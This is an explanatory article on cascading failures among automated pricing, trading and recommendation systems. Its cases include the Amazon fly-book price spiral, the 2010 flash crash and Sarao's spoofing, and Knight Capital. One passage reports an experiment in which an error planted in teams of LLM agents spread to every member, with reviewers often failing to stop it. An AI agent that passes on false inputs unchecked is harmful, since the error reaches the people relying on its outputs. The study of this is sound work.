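# Cascading failures between automated systems in finance and media: past cases and methods of detection

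## What is a cascading failure between automated systems?

A cascading failure, or cascade, is a failure that spreads because the failure or reaction of one part makes other parts fail or react in turn. In the textbook example, a power line trips, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, and the extra load trips those as well. Programs that set prices, trade shares or rank news can fail in a similar way because each uses other programs' output as input. One of the simplest recorded cases involves two booksellers and a book about flies.

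In April 2011, two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each listed a new copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, while the cheaper new copy cost $1,730,045.91. After a researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory went to buy the book, Eisen worked out the sellers' pricing rules by watching the prices change, as he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), drawing on CNN, says he watched them from 8 to 18 April. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

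A full cycle therefore multiplied the price by the product of the two rules:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

That is a rise of nearly 27% a day, enough to double the price about every three days. Soon after Eisen began watching, he saw bordeebook's copy priced at $3,536,675.57. Eight more cycles multiply that figure by about 6.70, which gives a price within $50 of the peak he recorded on 18 April, $23,698,655.93 (plus $3.99 shipping). This calculation is a useful check because the figures have changed in retelling. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) gives the lower multiplier as 0.9963, which would put the price at about $23.3 million after the same eight cycles. The Register (2011), which quoted Eisen's post within days, gives 0.9983.

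Each rule made sense by itself. A seller who owns a copy and slightly undercuts the competition will have the cheapest one on the page. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book. It had better customer ratings, and if they attracted a buyer, it would have to buy profnath's copy to fill the order, so it charged 27% more to cover the purchase. This is only a guess, but it explains why bordeebook always asked for more than the competition. Neither program checked whether a price was plausible, and a ceiling of $1,000 in either one would have stopped the climb.

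On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed the error. That correction also brought down bordeebook's price, which soon fell to $134.97, or 1.27059 times profnath's.

### The vocabulary of the case

*Coupling* is any link through which one system's output changes another's behaviour. Here the link was a public price. Lewis and Petit's *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis* distinguishes a dependency, which runs one way, from an interdependency, in which each side affects the other. It also sorts links by what connects the two sides: goods such as power or water, information, human decisions about money and staff, or physical closeness alone. Links between trading programs or recommenders are mostly informational. Such links take almost no money or effort to create and are hard to see. profnath needed no contract or cable to become connected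 to bordeebook, and quite possibly neither seller knew the connection existed.

Because the link ran both ways, it formed a loop of *positive feedback*, in which a change causes further change in the same direction. The outcome depended on whether the product of the multipliers exceeded 1. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, they would have multiplied the price by about 0.9966 in each cycle, and it would have fallen slowly towards zero.

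Coupling is *tight* when it leaves little time or slack to intervene. The booksellers were loosely coupled, since each cycle took a whole day, yet the price kept climbing for more than a week after Eisen first saw it. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016) note in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* that Amazon's documentation allowed sellers to change a price every 20 minutes. The two rules would need about 51 cycles to get from $134.97 back to the peak, which would take seven weeks at one cycle a day but only 17 hours at one every 20 minutes. At the faster rate, an owner who went home at six in the evening would find the climb nearly complete the next morning.

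The price was also an *emergent failure*, a harmful outcome of the whole system that does not appear when any component is tested alone. If profnath had tested its program against a competitor with a steady price, it would have seen only a 0.17% discount. Emergent failures also occur in physical systems. Carhart, Pregnolato and Rosenberg (2020), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviour within the Economic Infrastructure System-of-Systems*, describe a 2019 disruption at Victoria and London Bridge in which backup systems did not engage. No component had failed by its own rules. A key factor was that the power supply had not critically failed, so the signals that reached the backup systems were too weak to start them.

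"Emergent" in this sense does not mean mysterious. *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (Mogul, 2006) describes emergent behaviour as "not easily predictable" from the components. The word "easily" matters, because anyone who knew both booksellers' rules could have predicted the result with a pocket calculator, but nobody knew both. Carhart and colleagues make the related point that what surprises one observer may be obvious to another with different knowledge or tools.

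### Three patterns

Infrastructure engineers tend to define a cascade in terms of components failing. CIPedia's *Cascading Failure*, an entry in an online glossary of infrastructure protection, includes a definition that requires a disruption in one infrastructure to cause a component to fail in a second. This works for pipes and power lines, but pricing and trading programs seldom break, and the booksellers' programs worked perfectly throughout. A definition that covers such programs has to include reactions as well as failures, and it then covers two rather different things.

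One kind is the *passed-on error*, in which a system outputs something false, the next system accepts it as true, and so on down the line. An example is a trading program that sells on a fabricated news report. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, adds that the consequences often broaden at each step. In an experiment reported in *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted an error in teams of cooperating programs, each run by a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots. In five of the six software frameworks tested, every member of the team ended up adopting the error, and making some members reviewers did not reliably stop it. Because the researchers planted the error themselves, the experiment measures how far an error spreads but not how often one would arise.

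The other is *mutual amplification*, in which systems that are each working properly magnify one another's reactions, with no false statement involved. The two booksellers are a pure example. The most famous example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Chiodo and Müller compare such events to a dinner party that one of them attended. The host kept refilling the guest's plate because the host's custom was never to leave it empty, and the guest kept eating because the guest's custom was never to leave food. This went on until a third person explained the two customs to them.

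A *common-cause failure* can look like a cascade, but the systems involved need not influence one another. CIPedia's *Common Cause Failure* gives the International Atomic Energy Agency's definition, which is the failure of at least two components, systems or structures because of a single event or cause. For example, if a data supplier publishes a wrong price and a hundred funds sell on it in the same second, each would have sold even if the others had not existed. The risk grows with *monoculture*, the reliance of many decision-makers on the same or very similar models. If ten programs each fail on 1% of days, independently of one another, all ten will almost never fail together. If they share a model with a flaw that makes them fail on 1% of days, they will all fail on the same days, however many programs use the model.

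*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) states this point in general mathematical terms. When a fleet of AI agents is built on one model, the expected loss in the worst cases has a floor that adding more agents cannot lower. This result follows from the assumptions of the paper's mathematical model and is not based on observed losses. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how advanced AI changes the security of critical infrastructure, warns that a single compromise of a shared model could affect many operators at once, but notes that empirical evidence on how such failures spread between systems remains sparse.

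Real events can combine the patterns. Chiodo and Müller imagine several electricity companies that each control their customers' car chargers and appliances. Each company independently and correctly calculates that demand is lowest at two in the morning, and switches everything on then. The resulting surge is a common-cause failure, because all the companies acted on the same figures. If the surge causes a blackout, which then takes down the communication networks the companies need to switch the appliances off, these further failures are a cascade. Chiodo and Müller say this could happen but cite no instance of it.

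The distinction matters mainly because the remedies differ. Checking each input against a second source can stop a passed-on error, but it would not have helped the booksellers, whose inputs were all accurate. Cutting the links between systems stops both passed-on errors and mutual amplification but does not fix a shared flaw. Replacing half of the programs with a different model works well against a shared flaw but may not help against mutual amplification. Profnath and bordeebook already used different rules, and the price still climbed because the product of their multipliers was greater than 1.

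### Markets, recommenders and LLM agents

On a stock exchange, programs affect one another mainly through the *order book*, the list of all standing offers to buy and sell a share, sorted by price. Suppose buyers are offering $9.99 for 500 shares, $9.98 for another 300, and $9.90 for another 1,000. A program that sells 1,000 shares at once uses up the first two offers and sells its last 200 shares at $9.90. That one order has lowered the price by nine cents, and any program set to sell below $9.95 will now sell too.

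How far the price drops depends on *liquidity*, meaning how much can be bought or sold without moving the price much. Much of it comes from *market makers*, firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time and profit from the small gap between their two prices. They can usually cancel those offers in a fraction of a second, and many do when prices swing sharply. If the buyers at $9.99 and $9.98 were market makers who had just cancelled their offers, the same sale would go through entirely at $9.90 and use up all the demand at that price, so the next seller would have to accept less.

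A *futures contract* is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now. Traders can buy and sell futures on a share index, so a single contract covers hundreds of companies. The contract and the shares in the index should cost about the same, allowing for interest and dividends. Some firms run programs that buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other, which keeps the two markets in line but also spreads a fall in one to the other within moments.

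In media, the corresponding program is the *recommender*, which chooses or orders what a user sees. Typically, a model estimates how likely the user is to click on, watch, reply to or share each candidate item. The recommender combines these estimates into one score per item, giving some reactions more weight than others, and puts the highest-scoring items at the top. Users' responses then become data for later estimates, so each ranking affects the data used for later rankings.

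Something similar happens with Amazon's Buy Box, the panel that shows one seller as the default for a product. Chen and colleagues cite a figure that 82% of Amazon's sales pass through it. They found that, of the factors they could observe, a low price mattered most in winning the Buy Box, though customer feedback and ratings also mattered. A pricing program competing for the Buy Box therefore has to meet the criteria of Amazon's ranking program while reacting to other sellers' pricing programs. Such pricing programs are not rare. In a sample of 1,641 best-selling products, Chen and colleagues identified 543 sellers who were very likely using them, by looking for prices that tracked a target such as the lowest price on offer. The products these sellers offered had markedly more volatile prices, though the comparison cannot establish that the algorithms were the cause.

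An *LLM agent* is a program in which a large language model decides on actions and carries them out through software tools, such as searching the web, placing an order, publishing a post or writing to another agent. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) distinguishes deterministic agents, such as the controller of a heating system, from probabilistic ones, whose actions nobody can predict with certainty. LLM agents are usually probabilistic. Unlike older automation such as a pricing rule, which responds to one number, an LLM agent can respond to any text it receives, including a news article, an e-mail or another agent's summary of either. Two systems can therefore become coupled without any designer having planned a connection. An LLM agent can also take steps that no programmer listed beforehand. People still supply the overall goal, and Darius and colleagues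 knew of no agent that sets its own goals without one.

Most past cases of cascading failure in finance and media involved fixed rules or simple statistical models, so they are analogues of failures among modern AI systems rather than instances of them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the hazards that arise when AI systems interact, lists flash crashes under "non-AI examples", beside blackouts and the collapse of ecosystems. The arithmetic of a loop still applies to AI systems because it does not depend on what is inside the components, but the components may behave differently. Chiodo and Müller hold that interactions already hard to understand between predictable algorithms become harder still with AI. That seems likely, but they have no measurements to support it. An LLM agent in bordeebook's place might have refused to ask a million dollars for a textbook, which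 a fixed multiplier could never do. Or it might have taken profnath's price as evidence of what the book was worth and asked for more.

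## What happened when trading algorithms set off one another?

The best-documented cascade between trading programs took place on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when a large sale of futures preceded a collapse in which some American shares traded for a penny. Staff from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, spent almost five months reconstructing it and published the result as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Researchers have argued about the cause ever since, but much less about the order of events.

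### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

Shares had been falling all day on worries about Greek government debt. The trouble started in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. One contract was worth about $50,000, and it traded only on one electronic exchange, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). By early afternoon, offers to sell E-minis outweighed offers to buy by more than two to one, according to the criminal complaint reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*.

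At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned against a fall in price. The regulators did not name the company, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*. Its program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

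At first, long-term investors bought the futures, as did *high-frequency traders*, firms whose programs buy and sell many times a minute and seldom hold anything for long. Arbitrageurs also bought futures at the reduced price and simultaneously sold the corresponding shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the S&P 500. These trades spread the selling pressure from Chicago to the stock market.

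By 2:41 the high-frequency traders had bought about as much as they would hold, and began to sell as well. The E-mini fell about 3% in the next four minutes, and SPY fell with it. With few buyers left who were willing to keep the contracts, the high-frequency traders mostly sold to one another, creating what the regulators called "hot-potato" volume. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

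At 2:45:28, when offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini order book, less than 1% of the morning's level, an automatic safeguard at the CME stopped trading. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain how it worked in *The Flash Crash*, an account-by-account study of E-mini trading. The safeguard took effect when pending orders would have moved the price outside a preset range, six index points in either direction for the E-mini. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no order could execute. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does each morning. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied, and the E-mini soon began to rise.

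Individual shares had no such pause, and many kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop automatically after unusually large price moves, so buyers disappeared just as many *stop-loss orders*, instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level, reached the market. Many of these orders came from retail customers, and some could be filled only at *stub quotes*, placeholder prices far from the market that market makers post when they do not want to trade. As a result, shares in the consulting company Accenture sold for a penny, while other shares traded at $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Exchanges later cancelled these trades.

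By 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its level before the drop. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) describes the fall as about 1,000 points on the Dow Jones Industrial Average in four and a half minutes. That figure is closer to the loss for the whole day up to the low, since the Dow was already down more than 300 points at 2:42 and lost about 600 more in the next five minutes.

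### Why the program sold faster as others traded more

On an ordinary day, selling 9% of volume would have been cautious. Kirilenko and colleagues found that traders exchanged an average of 98.67 E-mini contracts a second, or about 5,900 a minute, on the three days before the crash. Nine per cent of that is roughly 530 contracts a minute, and at that pace the whole order would have taken about two hours and twenty minutes. Instead, the program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, or some 2,700 a minute, five times as fast, and finished the order in about 20 minutes. According to the regulators, the same company had needed more than five hours for a sale of this size earlier in the year, when it combined manual trading with several programs that took price and time into account as well as volume.

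The rule went wrong because trading volume doesn't show whether buyers are willing to keep what they buy. Suppose the program sells a contract to one high-frequency firm, which sells it to another, which sells it to a third. Volume has risen by three, but nobody has yet agreed to keep the contract. The program then treats all three trades as evidence that the market can absorb more. *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (Kyle, 2014), a set of conference slides, gives this explanation for why the program sold faster.

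The strength of the loop depended on how many times each contract the program sold changed hands within the minute. If that number is *n*, counting the original sale, each contract adds *n* to the volume and so 0.09 × *n* to the program's sales in the next minute. With *n* at 5, each contract sold leads to 0.45 of a contract a minute later, then 0.2, and so on, for a total of about 0.8 extra contracts. If *n* exceeded 11, each contract would lead to more than one other, and the program could accelerate on its own sales alone. It could also accelerate at a lower *n*, because other people's trading counted towards its 9% and a falling price draws in a great deal of trading. About 55,000 contracts traded in the 14 seconds before the pause, and under its rule the program would have responded by selling nearly 5,000.

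The trading programs amplified one another's actions, as the two booksellers' programs had, but they were much more tightly coupled. The selling program followed its rule, and the high-frequency programs kept their holdings small, as their owners intended. Testing the selling program against a recording of an ordinary day would have revealed nothing wrong, because the trading volume in a recording does not rise in response to the program's sales. Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, concluded in a speech quoted by Euromoney that high volume "is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity".

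### What the trading accounts showed

Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential exchange records that identified the accounts on both sides of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, over 15,000 accounts in all. They looked for intermediaries, which are accounts that trade steadily in both directions but hold only small net positions. To qualify, an account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the first three days, end those days with an average net position of no more than 5% of its volume, and stay very close to that position during the day. They labelled the 16 busiest of these accounts "High Frequency Traders" and the rest, of which 189 were active on an average day, "Market Makers". Because they sorted the accounts by their trading on the days before the crash, the crash could not affect the grouping.

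The High Frequency Traders and Market Makers could not come close to absorbing the sale of 75,000 contracts. On any of the four days, the High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined, and the Market Makers never more than 1,500. During the fall, investors making large one-way sales sold 33,944 more contracts than investors making large one-way purchases bought. Most of the difference was bought by a third type of trader, who moved in and out of larger positions and was probably selling shares to offset the futures. The arbitrage that spread the fall to the stock market therefore also kept the futures from falling further.

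The researchers next tested whether the intermediaries behaved differently during the crash. For every second, they related the change in each group's holdings to the price change in that second and in each of the previous 20 seconds. This relationship shifted for the Market Makers while prices fell. The test detected no shift for the High Frequency Traders, but a modest one could have gone undetected because the fall lasted only about 800 seconds. The High Frequency Traders sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively just before the pause, as the price dropped further, but they did this sort of quick selling every day.

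The High Frequency Traders' everyday trading did some harm, though. From 3 to 5 May they accounted for about 34% of *aggressive* selling, which means accepting a standing offer to buy instead of posting an offer to sell and waiting. Their share was 55% for the last 100 contracts before a price drop, but only 15% for the first 100 at the new, lower price. The pattern fits what economists call *quote sniping*, in which a fast trader takes the last offers at the old price before slower traders can withdraw them. The smallest step in the E-mini's price was worth $12.50 on a contract of about $50,000, so each such loss is small in a deep market. But when the market is running out of buyers, the same practice removes the few who remain.

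That may be why successive versions of the study have differed in tone. In a draft of May 2011, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In May 2014, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues wrote that these traders contributed to it by "demanding immediacy ahead of other market participants". The published version emphasises that their trading pattern did not change. All three can be true, since a firm that keeps trading in the same way can do more damage when conditions change. None of the versions can show how much the withdrawal of offers contributed, because the records include completed trades but not cancelled orders.

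### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' explanation starts with the mutual fund company's sale, which met a market already short of buyers. Eric Hunsader, chief executive of the market-data company Nanex, was an early critic of this explanation and told Euromoney that the sale was a red herring. In his analysis, the damage came from another trader who bought 3,000 of the company's contracts and sold them all within 50 milliseconds, breaking through all ten displayed levels of offers to buy. Funds and shares linked to the E-mini then had to reprice at once, and the burst of data overwhelmed the systems processing it. Nanex also held that the company's program never submitted orders that would execute immediately. But the economists Menkveld and Yueshen examined the company's trades and found that half of its orders were market orders, which execute immediately.

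Even if Hunsader is right about the 3,000 contracts, it is hard to treat them as a rival explanation to the large sale, because by his own account they came from it. The dispute over which trade broke the market is partly about which trade in a chain to call the cause. However, his account attributes the trigger to someone who may have meant to move the price, while the regulators' account does not require ill intent from anyone.

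In April 2015 the CFTC announced charges against Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from a house near Heathrow Airport. He used *spoofing*, which means placing orders to deceive others and cancelling them before they execute. The CFTC's complaint describes a program that typically placed four to six exceptionally large sell orders at successive price levels and moved them with the price, so that they stayed visible but too far from the market price to be filled. Any person or program reading the order book would see what looked like heavy selling about to arrive, and might sell first or withdraw an offer to buy.

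According to Hedgeweek's summary of the court order, Sarao ran the program for over four hours and 25 minutes on the day of the crash, and it changed its orders more than 81,000 times, while only 81 contracts traded. The orders amounted to between $170 million and over $200 million and made up 20 to 29% of all offers to sell. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. In *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the CFTC announced penalties of more than $38 million and his admission that he had contributed to the extreme imbalance in the order book.

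Sarao's orders could have contributed to the imbalance without causing the crash. Aldrich and colleagues, who included a former SEC commissioner, studied the day's trading at the scale of milliseconds. According to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, they agreed with the regulators' original report and blamed market conditions together with a large sell order "implemented in a particularly dislocating manner". They thought it "highly unlikely" (also quoted in Fortune, 2016) that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash. The timing gives this view some support, because Sarao cancelled the orders at 2:40 p.m., before the steepest part of the fall, although any buyers they had frightened off might still have been absent. The complaint also lists 12 example days on which he manipulated prices, among them 4, 5 and 10 May 2010, and only one of the 12 had a flash crash.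 His spoofing was clearly not enough to cause the crash without the large sale. It is harder to say whether the large sale would have been enough without his spoofing, because nobody can rerun the afternoon without his orders.

Menkveld and Yueshen, in a working paper subtitled *A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, look instead at the connection between markets. They argue that the usual arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash and the recovery. If so, the futures market lost its most important buyers at the worst time, since arbitrageurs could pass the pressure on to the much larger stock market. This suggests that links between markets can limit a crash as well as spread it. While the link held, it spread the fall to shares but also brought buyers to the futures, so its failure could have made the collapse in futures worse.

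The best-supported explanation is that the large sale triggered the crash and that thin liquidity made the sale dangerous. Sarao's orders probably made the market somewhat thinner. Economists led by David Easley reported that a measure of "order-flow toxicity", meant to detect one-sided trading, had been abnormal for hours before the crash.

### Four other episodes

The oldest well-known case, the crash of 19 October 1987, was only partly automated. The Dow fell 22.6% that day, still its largest one-day percentage loss. Many pension funds had bought *portfolio insurance*, a strategy that limits losses by selling index futures as prices fall. A formula determined how much to sell, but people often placed the orders. Prices had already fallen for several days after bad news about the American trade deficit and a proposed tax on takeovers, so the formulas required heavy selling. That pushed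 futures down, arbitrage carried the fall into shares, and the lower prices required more selling. The presidential commission under Nicholas Brady, which reported in January 1988, found that portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of futures that day, over 40% of the volume excluding trades by the exchange floor's own dealers. The next morning the Federal Reserve promised to lend freely, and the market stabilised, but it did not rebound as it did in 2010. The economist Richard Roll later objected that share prices fell in all the major markets that month, including in countries with hardly any portfolio insurance, so the feedback cannot be the whole explanation.

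Several large funds that chose shares by statistical formula lost heavily from 7 to 9 August 2007. The losses were almost invisible from outside, and the S&P 500 rose on the first two of those days. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo tested a simple strategy of this kind on historical prices. Without borrowed money, it lost almost 7% in those three days and then regained most of the loss on 10 August. They hypothesize that one fund sold a large portfolio quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. This lowered the value of the same shares held by funds with similar formulas, which then sold too to reduce their borrowing. In this account, the losses could spread through shared holdings, a form of monoculture, even if no fund watched another's orders. Khandani and Lo inferred this from prices and did not see the funds' accounts.

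Between 9:33 and 9:45 on the morning of 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 16 hundredths of a percentage point, which means their price rose, and then climbed back. A move of this size normally follows major news, but none came out at 9:33. A weak report on retail sales had come out an hour earlier. A joint staff report published by American regulators in 2015 found no single cause. It did find that automated trading firms accounted for more than half of the trading during those minutes, and that many participants kept trading but cut the size of their offers, so each order moved the price further. No exchange halted trading, and the price reversed without intervention. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded from the episode that the crash of 2010 had not been an isolated event.

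Sterling fell about 9% against the dollar within minutes on 7 October 2016, shortly after midnight in London, and quickly recovered much of the loss. The Markets Committee of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, investigated and again found no single trigger. The time of day contributed, because few experienced currency traders were at work. Banks that had sold options on sterling probably had to sell the currency as it fell to limit their risk, much as portfolio insurers had done with shares. The CME paused trading in sterling futures, as it had paused the E-mini in 2010, but this time the pause seems to have made matters worse, because some programs trading the currency itself used the futures price as an input and stopped trading when it no longer updated.

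The two pauses had opposite effects because the traders who might have bought were in different situations. In 2010 the pause gave E-mini buyers time to return to the only exchange where the contract traded. In 2016 it deprived traders in another market, which stayed open, of price information. A pause would have helped little in August 2007, when no market-wide price had moved far enough to justify one. The evidence about algorithms also differs between episodes. The selling rule is well documented for 1987, the common holdings of 2007 are an inference, and in 2014 and 2016 investigators could describe how liquidity disappeared but not what set it off.

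### Knight Capital, a failure that hardly spread

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in installing software. The SEC set out the details in an order against the firm in October 2013. Knight had written new code for its order-routing system to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail customers. The code reused an old setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted.

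A technician copied the new code to seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the eighth. When customers' orders arrived with the reused setting switched on, that server started Power Peg. The function was supposed to break a large order into small ones and stop when it had filled the total. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that kept count, and nobody had retested Power Peg. The server therefore never registered an order as complete and kept sending small orders. Trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

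In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight unintentionally ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, prices moved by more than 10% while Knight's orders made up over half the trading. Yet the S&P 500 finished the day only about 0.3% lower. Outside investors rescued Knight within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

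Knight's erroneous orders involved much more money than the mutual fund company's selling program, so size alone cannot explain why the disruption spread so little. A likely reason is that Knight's purchases and sales nearly cancelled out across the market. They distorted individual prices but barely moved the index, so arbitrageurs had no general fall to pass on to the futures market. Other traders could also profit by taking the opposite side of Knight's orders, which absorbed the error instead of repeating it, and Knight kept trading with them at bad prices until someone stopped the servers. Unlike the selling program of 2010, Power Peg was also faulty by itself, and Knight could have discovered that by testing a single server.

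### Thousands of crashes shorter than a second and a half

Trading programs might also set one another off many times a day, too quickly for anyone to notice. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, claimed to have found 18,520 such events in American share prices between 2006 and 2011. (They published a revised version in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.) A spike counted if a share ticked upwards at least ten times before ticking down and gained more than 0.8%, all in under 1.5 seconds. Crashes had to meet the same criteria in the opposite direction. The paper describes this as more than one event per trading day, but the average would be about 12 a day across the market even if the data covered all six years, or about 1,500 trading days.

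"Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time" argues that very fast price crashes and spikes show an abrupt change from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone. The change appears at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes, with many more events at shorter durations. The paper attributes this to crowding, in which programs have time for only a few simple strategies, so many use the same one and trade in the same direction at once. If this is right, trading programs have herded thousands of times without any human participation.

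Hunsader, who criticized the regulators' report, is a co-author, and Nanex's data made the search possible. But a list of prices does not show who traded. Ten falling trades in half a second could be ten programs reacting to one another, or one program selling heavily. Golub, Keane and Poon, in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), examined the four most volatile months of the same period and mainly favored the single-seller explanation.

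This explanation depends on an American rule about where brokers may send orders. Dozens of venues trade the same shares, and the rule generally forbids an exchange to execute an order at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. But it protects only the best offer on each exchange, not the offers behind it. A trader in a hurry can also use an *intermarket sweep order*, which an exchange executes immediately without checking prices elsewhere, on condition that the trader simultaneously sends orders to take the best offers on the other exchanges. The order can then keep executing on one exchange at worse and worse prices, even if other exchanges still have better offers behind their best ones. A single large sweep can therefore produce ten consecutive trades at falling prices in a few milliseconds, without anyone else reacting.

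Golub and colleagues found that these orders accounted for most of the events they examined. This seriously weakens the claim that the 18,520 events are evidence of a machine ecology, though it does not rule out that programs reacted to one another in some of them, or in the moments after a sweep. Gao and Mizrach, using a different definition of a market breakdown, found breakdowns in every year from 1993 to 2011 and, apart from the financial crisis, fewer after the routing rule took effect. Both findings are hard to reconcile with an abrupt change for the worse. To determine whether programs reacted to one another in a particular event, a researcher would need account-level records like those Kirilenko and colleagues had for the E-mini, covering every exchange on which the share traded.

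## What happens when ranking and recommendation systems feed one another?

Users' reactions to one recommender's ranking affect what it and other recommenders show next, so popularity can reinforce itself, much as the two booksellers' prices did. Unlike the booksellers' loop, this one depends on people, because a post spreads only if somebody clicks on it, shares it or copies it, so it is hard to tell how much of any given cascade was due to software.

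### The engagement loop

Suppose a recommender has two new posts, each of which would get a click from 5% of the people who saw it. It shows each post to ten people. By chance, the first gets two clicks and the second gets none. A post with a 5% click rate has a 60% chance of getting no clicks from ten people. If the program relies only on these counts, it will estimate the click rates at 20% and zero and show only the first post from then on. It will never correct its estimate for the second, because a post that nobody sees gets no clicks. Recommenders commonly reduce this effect by deliberately showing some items whose click rates are uncertain and by using estimates from similar items, but most of the training data still comes from items that earlier rankings put near the top.

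Sharing makes exposure compound. If each share puts a post in front of 80 people and 1% of them share it in turn, each share leads to an average of 0.8 more, and one initial share produces a total of five, including itself. If the recommender shows each share to 90 people instead, an eighth more, the total doubles to ten. Above 100 people per share, each share leads to more than one other, and the post keeps spreading until it runs out of new people to reach or people lose interest.

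Popularity on one platform also affects trending topics and suggested searches elsewhere, as well as publishers that depend on advertising. According to evidence in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), websites design content to suit social media ranking algorithms because a higher ranking brings traffic, and therefore advertising money. Users also copy successful posts from one platform to another. These posts have an advantage over ordinary new ones because they have already done well with an audience.

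### Eight parallel charts

An item's history on a real platform happens only once, so it is hard to tell whether the item became popular because it was good or because people saw that it was popular. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by running several copies of the same market at once. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of them from a site for teenagers. Participants could listen to songs, rate them and download them for free.

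The site randomly assigned 20% of participants to an independent group, which saw only the names of bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds", in which participants also saw how many times earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. Two experiments used this design, each with about 700 people per world. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw them in a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top.

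In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Which songs became hits also varied more between worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Participants were assigned at random, so the visible download counts must have caused these differences. Quality still mattered. The songs the independent group liked best never did very badly, and the ones it liked least never did extremely well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible.

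Across the eight worlds of the first experiment, participants made 6,626 downloads, or only about 17 per song in each world, so a few early downloads were enough to put a song visibly ahead. Both inequality and unpredictability were greater in the second experiment, which made the counts more prominent and also sorted the list. The more prominent counts may not explain the increase, because people may have just clicked on what was at the top. The share of women among the participants had also risen from 36% to 74%. The sorted list is the more relevant design for judging recommenders, because they also sort what they show.

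In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts planted an error in the same kind of market. They let real download counts build up, then showed some later participants the ranking upside down, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real. The best songs climbed back over time, however, and participants who saw the inverted ranking downloaded less music overall. Such a loop can correct itself, but slowly and only where people can judge quality for themselves. People can judge a song after half a minute of listening, but they usually can't judge a news report about a stranger on their own.

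### Christchurch, March 2019

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the first attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, gave the company's account five days later in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. Fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast live, and the original video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it. The first user report arrived 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. By then someone had posted a link to a copy on 8chan, a message board popular with extremists.

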